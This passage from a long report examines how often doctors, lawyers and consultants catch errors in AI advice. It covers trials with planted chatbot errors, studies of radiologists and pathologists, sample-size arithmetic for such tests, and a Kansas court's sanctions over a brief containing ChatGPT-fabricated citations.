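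Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice also shows when an overall improvement doesn't come from catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A seller could truthfully advertise the overall gain to a buyer who cares only about whether users catch wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt right advice, but also less likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

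The methods in this research are more useful to an employer than its numbers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had used lay people or crowd workers. Most also asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, which Schemmer's measures require. Schemmer and colleagues warn that answering first may make people less inclined to accept the AI's answer. If the real product shows its answer straight away, such a test probably overstates how often users will catch errors.

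### Separating deference from ordinary mistakes

The Madrid trial helps separate automation bias from mistakes doctors would have made anyway, because the assistant's suggestions were hidden from the doctors in some consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations, after adjustment. When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, their first diagnosis still agreed with it in 38.8%. Those doctors can't have been deferring to the AI, so they made the same mistake independently, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Automation bias therefore can't explain all of the agreement when the suggestion was visible.

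Deference is therefore at most the difference between the two, estimated at 17.0 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8). The difference was not statistically significant, but this is not evidence that doctors did not defer, because the result is compatible with both no deference and a great deal of it.

A hidden group also has a drawback, because it shows how much doctors deferred overall but not which doctors deferred or in which consultations. An employer who wants to know about individuals has to ask doctors for their first answers and accept the distortion this causes.

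Agreement with a wrong suggestion is also not the reverse of the catch rate, because a doctor may reject the suggestion and choose another wrong diagnosis. The trial's published counts put a rough ceiling on the catch rate. When the doctors could see the suggestions, their first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, and in 73 it agreed with a right suggestion. If all 73 of those diagnoses were right, at most 6 right diagnoses came from the 51 consultations in which the suggestion was wrong. That is a catch rate of at most 12%. The same subtraction for the hidden suggestions leaves 14 right diagnoses in 47 consultations, or at most 30%. These are small counts, and the trial wasn't designed for this comparison. But 12% is low even for hard cases, and the headline gain in accuracy gives no hint of it. (The headline also counts any of three diagnoses, so a doctor who put the AI's wrong suggestion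 first could still score a success with her second.)

### Good, middling and bad advice

Dividing outputs into right and wrong may still be too coarse. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University, who study how people work with machines, argue for testing users with strong, mediocre and poor AI advice and examining the results for each level separately. In their largest study, described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

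The researchers scored participants on how much higher they rated emergency patients than the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop means roughly that they no longer told the two groups apart, and a larger drop means that they worried more about the non-emergency patients. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. The two should in principle have made up for each other's errors, but the misleading predictions cancelled the nurses' advantage.

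An average would hide this. Suppose a product gave the best kind of advice in 90% of cases, improving nurses' performance by 60%, and the worst kind in 10%, reducing it by 110%. Performance would improve by 43% on average, although in one case in ten the nurses would have done better without the advice.

The predictive AI in this study gave a percentage and no written argument. The percentage appeared as a solid red bar, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). A chatbot's prose gives users more to check and also more to be persuaded by, so the effect may be larger or smaller with a chatbot. Most participants were students, which also limits how far the effect size generalizes. The study's design carries over to chatbots better than its effect size does. A middling chatbot output might list the right diagnosis third, or name the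 right diagnosis but leave out an urgent test.

### How many wrong outputs a test needs

Only the wrong outputs provide any information about the catch rate. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a checker raises it from 60% to 75%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two catch rates c₁ and c₂ with average m, the number of wrong outputs needed in each group is

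**n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂))]² ÷ (c₂ − c₁)²**

With 0.60 and 0.75, m is 0.675, the numerator is about 3.41 and the denominator is 0.0225, so n is about 152.

If the product is wrong 2% of the time, each group has to review 7,600 outputs to see 152 wrong ones. At 20 cases per doctor, that takes 380 doctors per group. If testers plant errors in half the outputs, each group needs only 304 cases, which 16 doctors can review. Testers therefore plant errors, so the AI in a trial is usually wrong far more often than the same kind of product in real use.

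The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but they aren't quite, because a doctor who is careless in one case is often careless in others. If each doctor sees k wrong outputs, and r is the correlation between results from the same doctor, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With ten wrong outputs per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 (an invented but modest figure), 152 becomes about 220. The increase is usually smaller if each doctor works in both groups, as in Madrid.

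The trial's result was unclear because it had too few wrong suggestions. It had 51 in one group and 47 in the other, but by the same formula it needed about 135 in each to detect a difference between 38.8% and 55.8%, even if the cases were independent.

Users tend to be more suspicious when errors are common, so a test with planted errors may overstate both the catch rate and the spoil rate in normal use. An employer with enough staff can plant errors in 10% of outputs instead of 50%, but the test then needs 1,520 cases per group. An easier check is to compare each doctor's first few cases with her last few, to see whether she became more suspicious as she encountered more errors.

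## How often clinicians accept wrong AI advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's advice and offered it to 44 registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. They describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference sources, or both.

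The researchers randomly assigned 22 of the doctors to see GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, which the researchers describe as error-free. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

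Doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the control group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors given flawed advice had the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the control group, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages don't show how the doctors did when the advice was wrong, because half of the vignettes in the planted-error group came with good advice. If this group matched the control group's 90.5% on the three vignettes with good advice, it must have got 61.7% right on the other three to average 76.1% overall. The same calculation with the adjusted gap gives about 54%. So the doctors probably got the top diagnosis right in between 54% and 62% of the vignettes with wrong advice.

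Even that estimate overstates how often doctors who read the wrong advice caught the error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, but the formula for final error counts a doctor who never saw a wrong recommendation as having caught it. If the doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT got 90.5% right, then those who did were right only about half the time on the vignettes with planted errors.

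The trial doesn't show whether flawed AI is worse than no AI, because both groups had AI. An assistant that was wrong in half the cases did net harm only if these doctors would have got more than 76.1% of the diagnoses right on their own, and nobody measured that. In another trial by the same team, physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. That would suggest that even a half-wrong assistant is better than none, but the vignettes were probably harder. (In the planted-error trial the doctors got around 60% right even with wrong advice, which is unlikely to have helped them.)

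The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. The trained doctors missed many errors, but they might have missed more without the training. The team has since tried warnings as well, in a trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

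### Whether any wrong information would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have had this effect. This seems a fair criticism of the design. A textbook with three wrong pages would presumably also have lowered the scores, and that would not be automation bias. To attribute the effect to automation, the researchers would have needed another group of doctors who got the same wrong text from a different source.

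In an experiment Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. This is good evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians about equally whether they think it comes from an AI or a human expert, at least for short pieces of advice in an experiment.

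The reply is harder to apply to an AI's omissions. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On examinations showing cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers had been told nothing false about those cancers and were looking at an unmarked image, just as they had without the AI.

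An unmarked image from a system that marks cancers may well amount to a false statement that the breast is healthy, with the same influence as a colleague who had looked and found nothing. If so, "inaccurate information" has to include the absence of a warning, which is what aviation researchers meant by an omission error. The study was small, and its organisers included an unusually large number of AI errors. But it has the comparison that the trial in Pakistan lacks, and for those cancers, using the AI was clearly worse than having no AI.

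Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that doctors don't defer to machines in any special way. This affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. If doctors also accept wrong advice from colleagues, a course on the particular failings of chatbots may not help much. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is a safer adviser than a specialist on the phone should compare how often each is wrong and how easily doctors can tell.

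### Other trials with language models

The pooled evidence on language models mostly concerns average performance rather than the effect of wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The studies differed widely, and the risk of publication bias was substantial. In pooled studies of older decision-support software, used for tasks such as reading heart traces, wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

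In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, both unaided and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model. When their unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, though the confidence interval is wide (51.0% to 78.4%). When their unaided answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

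In other words, the physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about 35% of the cases where they could have, and gave up a wrong answer for a right one in about 64%. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, unlike the people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer's team, who switched at nearly the same rate either way. (The physicians' resistance was much weaker when the advice came with a citation.)

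The physicians caught an estimated 46% or so of the model's errors, based on multiplying their unaided accuracy by the share of right answers they kept. This assumes that the questions the model got wrong were no harder for the physicians than the rest. They probably were harder, since some questions are hard for both physicians and models, so the real figure is probably lower.

The other study looks much more reassuring. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult vignettes about kidney disease to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France. The 53 in the AI group first listed up to three diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their list. Their final lists included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without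 AI. Only 1 of 69 initially right responses became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

But 69 is probably too large a denominator. The AI group's first lists contained the right diagnosis 25.4% of the time. If the group did about half of the trial's 556 evaluations, that comes to around 70 right responses. So the 69 seem to be all of the group's right first responses, including those where GPT-5 was also right and there was no wrong advice to resist. The number of clinicians who had a right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

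The scoring was also lenient. Each clinician could list three diagnoses, so she could add GPT-5's wrong diagnosis, keep her own right one, and still be counted as right. In a real emergency she might have to act on one of them. As in Schemmer's experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice may also have made the clinicians less willing to change their answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first.

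In 178 responses, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the clinicians corrected only 85 of them. GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis on its list 77.1% of the time, far more often than the clinicians who used it. For this group and these cases, under-reliance led to many more wrong answers than over-reliance did.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who can't tell from a single case that the AI is wrong might still find out by watching how her patients do over time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They read that an AI had classified each patient's sensitivity to the drug as high or low. In fact there was no working AI, and the labels were unrelated to how the patients responded.

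Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 labeled "high" and 30 labeled "low". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of label. The physicians treated 89.3% of the "high" patients and 55.7% of the "low" patients. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' average rating was 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" patients.

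In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians again treated the "high" patients much more often than the others (78.3% against 36.8%), and they rated the drug at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Part of the explanation is that following the labels changed what the physicians saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "high" patients and saw about 19 recover, but treated only about 17 "low" patients and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rate is the same, but someone who remembers the number of recoveries rather than the rate will think the AI was right. This explanation is weaker for the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover anyway, which should have made her doubt the drug.

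Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting the labels may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was tested or experimental. Doctors also normally have good reason to follow established classifications. The ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes are harder to defend. Still, I doubt that figures from an invented disease with two possible actions would carry over to a hospital ward.

 

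In real practice, a doctor knows something about the diseases she treats, which should make a bad classification easier to notice. But she usually learns the outcomes weeks or months later, if at all, and never in an orderly series of 60, which should make it harder.

The physicians in the first experiment also said how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how closely they followed the labels, so employers probably can't identify careful users by asking who is sceptical of AI.

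An earlier version of the study, which used anonymous internet users and did not explicitly mention AI, found the same pattern. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that AI is not the important factor. It is also discouraging for anyone relying on medical training as a safeguard, because the physicians had practised for more than ten years on average and made the same mistake as the internet users.

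### Whether experience protects

Experience seems to help in tasks with medical images. Sánchez summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

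Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The most experienced group therefore caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as the least experienced, but still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

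This comparison is also between wrong and right advice, and the radiologists would have misjudged some of those mammograms without any advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, and on some scans the AI had marked one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, each group probably had only three people, so this is weak evidence that experience gives complete protection.

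*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied a pathology task with a working predictive model. Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells in the sample. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 images, and did so again two weeks later with the model's prediction on the screen.

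The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of test. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a pathologist whose first estimate was right followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI moved a pathologist from wrong to right. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although on average it brought the estimates closer to the true percentages.

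The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong to begin with, so it is not the share of wrong advice that pathologists accept. If the pathologist had been right and the AI wrong in 150 of the estimates, pathologists would have given way in about a quarter of those. Some of the 38 may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who looks at the same tissue twice could easily say 24% and then 26%, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

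Most of the AI's influence was smaller than a reversal. On average, the final estimate was about halfway between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. If she first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, she would end up near 30%, which feels like a sensible compromise but is on the other side of the threshold from her first estimate. More experienced pathologists moved less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15.

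Being less swayed by AI advice helps only when the advice is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of accurate advice. Experience may therefore raise the catch rate partly by making people harder to persuade in general. That would also raise the spoil rate, because they would reject correct advice more often when their own judgment was wrong.

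None of these image studies used generative AI, and there is less evidence on whether experience protects clinicians against a chatbot's errors. Bentegeac and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much clinicians gained from GPT-5, but their trial was too small to rule this out, and a gain in overall accuracy doesn't measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice. Experience may help less with prose, which is harder to check than a marked spot on an image. But an experienced physician is more likely than a junior colleague to have already thought of the right diagnosis.

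*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that fully trained clinicians and trainees responded differently to right and wrong suggestions from a decision-support system for diagnosing autism. Overall, participants were right 62.5% of the time when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were no better at knowing when to be confident.

The share of AI errors that clinicians catch in any published study depends partly on who took part. *Do as AI say*, an online experiment on how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, had a sample skewed towards less experienced physicians, so it may overstate how readily senior physicians would follow wrong advice. A trial made up mostly of consultants may understate how readily residents would follow it, which matters to an employer whose product will mostly serve residents.

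### Difficulty, time pressure and earlier correct advice

Difficult cases lower the catch rate in two ways. The doctor is less likely to have a right answer of her own, and if she has one, she is probably less sure of it and quicker to give it up. The formula from the hotel-review study illustrates the first effect. If doctors keep 65% of their right answers when given wrong advice, whether the case is easy or hard, the catch rate is 52% on cases where they are right 80% of the time unaided and 26% on cases where they are right 40% of the time.

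There is less evidence for the second effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The pathologists in Rosbach's study relied slightly less on the AI when they had been confident in their first estimate. The doctors in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues also caught few of the errors in deliberately difficult vignettes, though this may reflect the first effect as much as the second.

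If an AI tends to fail on the same cases a doctor finds hard, its errors will fall where she is least able to catch them. This would be less of a problem if the AI failed mainly on easy cases, as the algorithm in the nurse study sometimes did.

The effect of time pressure on automation bias is unclear, though FDA's guidance treats it as making the bias worse. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a right estimate for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread in both, that difference could be chance.

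There is better evidence that the pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance but is not large. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research outside medicine in which people relied on automation less when time was short. A countdown also poorly simulates a busy shift, where a doctor is tired, has other patients waiting and can decide which answers to check. Doctors in the Pakistan trial had more than twelve minutes per vignette and still missed a large share of the planted errors, so the problem can arise without time pressure.

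*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect whether they accepted the suggestions that followed. Dratsch and colleagues designed their study around the idea that a run of correct advice would make people less careful, and began with ten correct suggestions. But all of their radiologists saw those ten, so the study can't measure their effect.

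That is some evidence against the idea, but only for short sequences. A physician has little reason to stop checking after a handful of good suggestions from an unfamiliar source, but she has quite a good reason after using the same product every day for a year and finding it right nearly every time she checked. Employers most need to know how often these long-term users catch errors.

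## How lawyers and other professionals check AI output

The best-known mistake that chatbots make in legal work is inventing court decisions, complete with names, dates and page numbers, which lawyers then cite to support their arguments. It should also be the easiest mistake to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database, lawyer or not, can look up a citation and find that the decision does not exist. Yet licensed lawyers keep filing invented cases, years after a Manhattan judge sanctioned two of them in 2023 for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. These failures are a problem for expert-only access, which relies on experts to catch errors that lay people would miss.

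### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The latest split between lawyers and people representing themselves covers only the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives about the same split for early June, when there were 1,058 American cases.

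These figures don't show that lawyers are more careful than lay people, or how often either group files something false. Let N be the number of AI-assisted documents filed, q the share that contain fabricated material when filed, and d the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision that reaches the database. Then

**entries = N × q × d**

and only the left side is known. Suppose American lawyers have filed a million AI-assisted documents and half of the bad ones reached the database. Then 587 entries would mean that q is about 0.12%. If they have filed 100,000 and one bad document in twenty reached the database, q is about 12%. (All of these inputs are invented.) Even a reliable figure for q would mix two things that a buyer needs to know separately, how often the AI fabricates and how often the lawyer catches it.

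There is a little evidence about how many filings are AI-assisted. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. If that is typical, the number of AI-assisted filings is very large and most of them never cause a recorded problem. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

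But d may be small too, because a fake citation is counted only if someone looks it up and a judge writes about it. Charlotin explains that the database leaves out mere allegations and doesn't track fake citations more broadly. Counts also depend on who is counting and how. National Magazine (2026) describes a separate Canadian tally of 138 decisions that flagged fictitious citations up to mid-April. In about a quarter of them, the court had neither found nor presumed that AI was responsible.

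The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better AI models. He is probably right that models now invent fewer cases, but the count would also fall if the errors became harder to notice.

### One brief with five signatures

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) describes in unusual detail how such errors reach a judge. Lexos Media IP had sued Overstock over patents on changing the cursor image on a website. The two sides had agreed on a definition of "cursor image", but Lexos's technical expert left out half of it in his report. In June 2025, Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony, and Lexos had until July 7 to respond.

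Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with over thirty years' experience, wrote most of the response. His sworn declaration, in Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), reproduces his ChatGPT prompts. He first described the expert's mistake and asked ChatGPT to "fashion an argument that the report should not be struck". It returned five citations with quotations, and he put several into his draft. For the second draft he typed, "Taking the role of a judge, write an order that denies the motion", because he thought this would turn up the most relevant decisions. Both prompts specified which side had to win, and ChatGPT supplied legal authority that closely fitted the argument.

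Seth meant to check the citations before filing but didn't. His mother and aunt were both dying in hospital, and he later said he had either believed the check was done or been too distracted to do it.

Four other lawyers signed the brief. An associate at the Texas firm leading the case went through Seth's draft, but only to add exhibit numbers and suggest small typographical changes. He was the most junior person on the case, and nobody had asked him to review the law. The firm's managing member, who was lead attorney, and a senior counsel, who was abroad on holiday when the brief was filed, never looked at it. The local lawyer in Kansas received the brief on the day it was due and read all of it. He had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier filing, but this time nothing drew his attention, so he didn't look anything up.

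The Texas firm also had a rule against using AI to draft court documents. The rule didn't apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, but the firm's lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect he had used AI. The ban seems to have given them a reason to think there was nothing to check, much as an automated aid does when it gives no warning.

The five reviewers did not check the citations independently. Four left them to Seth, directly or through a colleague, and Seth had left them to ChatGPT. If all five had worked independently and each had caught 60% of errors, they would together have missed about 1% (0.4 multiplied by itself five times).

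Overstock's lawyers found the errors and attached a table of them to their reply. Eight days later, Lexos asked for permission to file a corrected brief. The judge didn't notice the problem until she reached that request several months later. In February 2026 she held that all five signers had broken the rule that requires a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing, a duty they could not delegate. She fined Seth $5,000, revoked his permission to appear in her court and ordered him to report himself to the disciplinary authorities. The two senior Texas lawyers had to pay $3,000 each, and the associate paid nothing. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* puts the total at $12,000 for four lawyers, which leaves $1,000 for the local lawyer.

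The false material also hurt the client, because removing it left only three of the brief's case citations to support its argument.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

The order lists eleven problems in the brief, and only one involves a wholly invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. Most of the others involve real decisions that do not contain the quoted words, do not support the brief's point, or both.

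These errors take different amounts of skill to catch. A paralegal can find out in a minute that *Hockett* doesn't exist. A false quotation takes slightly longer, because someone has to open the decision and search for the words. The brief's use of *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, a real decision, is harder to check. The brief cited it for the claim that courts may admit an expert's opinion even if it rests on a partly wrong definition. The appeals court did allow one expert's evidence in that case despite objections to his method. But in a footnote on the same page that the brief cited, it also upheld the exclusion of other expert evidence, partly because that evidence rested on a wrong reading of the patent. To see that the decision hurts Lexos, a checker has to read both passages and understand why the second one matters here. Expert-only access makes sense for this kind of error because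 catching it takes a lawyer's skill.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a vendor's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions probably make up more than 26% of the errors lawyers actually file, because a court that finds one invented case can already impose a sanction and may not read the real cases closely. When the judge in the Lexos case checked each authority, the invented case was the exception.

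Pointing out an error doesn't always get it fixed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In a Louisiana case reported in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The filing contained seven false or misrepresented quotations.

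Software that looks up citations automatically can't catch mistakes that don't involve a bad citation. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a judge in Washington state on a filing, probably written by a chatbot, that described the law accurately but had nothing to do with the case. It would be even harder to notice that a brief left out the client's best argument, for the same reason that doctors struggle with omissions.

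### Specialist research tools

Companies that sell legal databases have offered their own AI tools as the remedy. These tools search a collection of real legal documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Some sellers claimed that this produced "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report a Stanford study that was the first preregistered test of such claims. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, even if every case it cited was real. Searching real documents makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misinterpret them.

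These error rates describe products from early 2024 and should not be applied to today's versions. They also cover the tools alone, so they help estimate p but not the lawyer's catch rate. In a later experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a specialist tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced more. The students were not yet lawyers and o1-preview is long out of date, but the experiment used the right measure because it counted the hallucinations left in the work they handed in.

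Some of the court cases involve specialist tools. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 117 named the tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. About 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model. A buyer can't tell from these counts which kind of tool is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each.

### Consultants and other professions

The best-known experiment on professionals outside medicine and law dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed one problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but the interview notes showed why it was mistaken. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved the problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. Among the GPT-4 users, those also given a short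 training in using it were at the lower end of that range.

On this problem, the consultants clearly did worse with the AI than without it, although their colleagues did better with it on tasks that suited the AI. The training result is one more reason not to assume that a course in prompting will help users catch a larger share of errors.

Service workers skip checking AI-generated content mainly because nobody pays attention to the mistakes, according to a March 2026 paper cited in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). But attention from others is not always enough, since lawyers still file briefs with AI errors even though opposing lawyers scrutinize them. Two American federal judges also issued error-filled rulings in 2025 after failing to verify AI output, according to Straight Arrow News.

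### How law differs from medicine

Checking takes less work in law, at least for the most common errors, because a lawyer can open the cited decision. But lawyers use chatbots to save time, and reading every cited decision uses up much of the time saved.

Feedback is also faster in litigation than in medicine, because a doctor has no opponent paid to find mistakes. Overstock's lawyers had that job and found fault with the brief within about a month. But a contract or a letter of advice gets no hostile reader until something goes wrong, which may take years, so a law firm's record in court does not show that its other AI-assisted work is sound.

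Lawyers are penalized publicly and by name, but the amounts are usually modest. Among the 158 American lawyer entries for which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. If a lawyer values an hour at $300, a three-hour check of a brief costs $900. A $3,000 fine alone would justify that cost only if an unchecked brief had more than a 30% chance of leading to one, and the real chance is surely much lower. Damage to reputation must deter more than the fine does. Seth, who works mostly alongside other firms, told the court that they would now be less likely to hire him.

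Some lawyers still file invented cases, even though they can check citations easily, get quick feedback and are personally liable. Nobody has measured lawyers and doctors on comparable errors, so this doesn't show that lawyers catch fewer. Many of the doctors in the trials read wrong advice and were persuaded by it, whereas none of the Lexos lawyers opened the database, where they could have recognised a missing case at once. All five would probably have done well at finding invented citations in a test that asked them to examine outputs with planted errors. To learn whether its lawyers check at all in their normal work, a firm would have to check the citations in briefs they have already signed.

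## Arranging the expert's review

The lawyers who signed the Lexos brief had a legal database and a duty to use it, but nothing in their work process made any of them open it. An employer can build the check into the work by deciding whether users see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, what the AI shows to support its answer, and how much effort it takes to disagree.

### Answering before or after seeing the AI

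A doctor who reads "heart attack" in an AI's answer may never think of the aorta. The obvious remedy is to make her commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing functions, designs that force people to think before accepting advice, can reduce over-reliance on AI.

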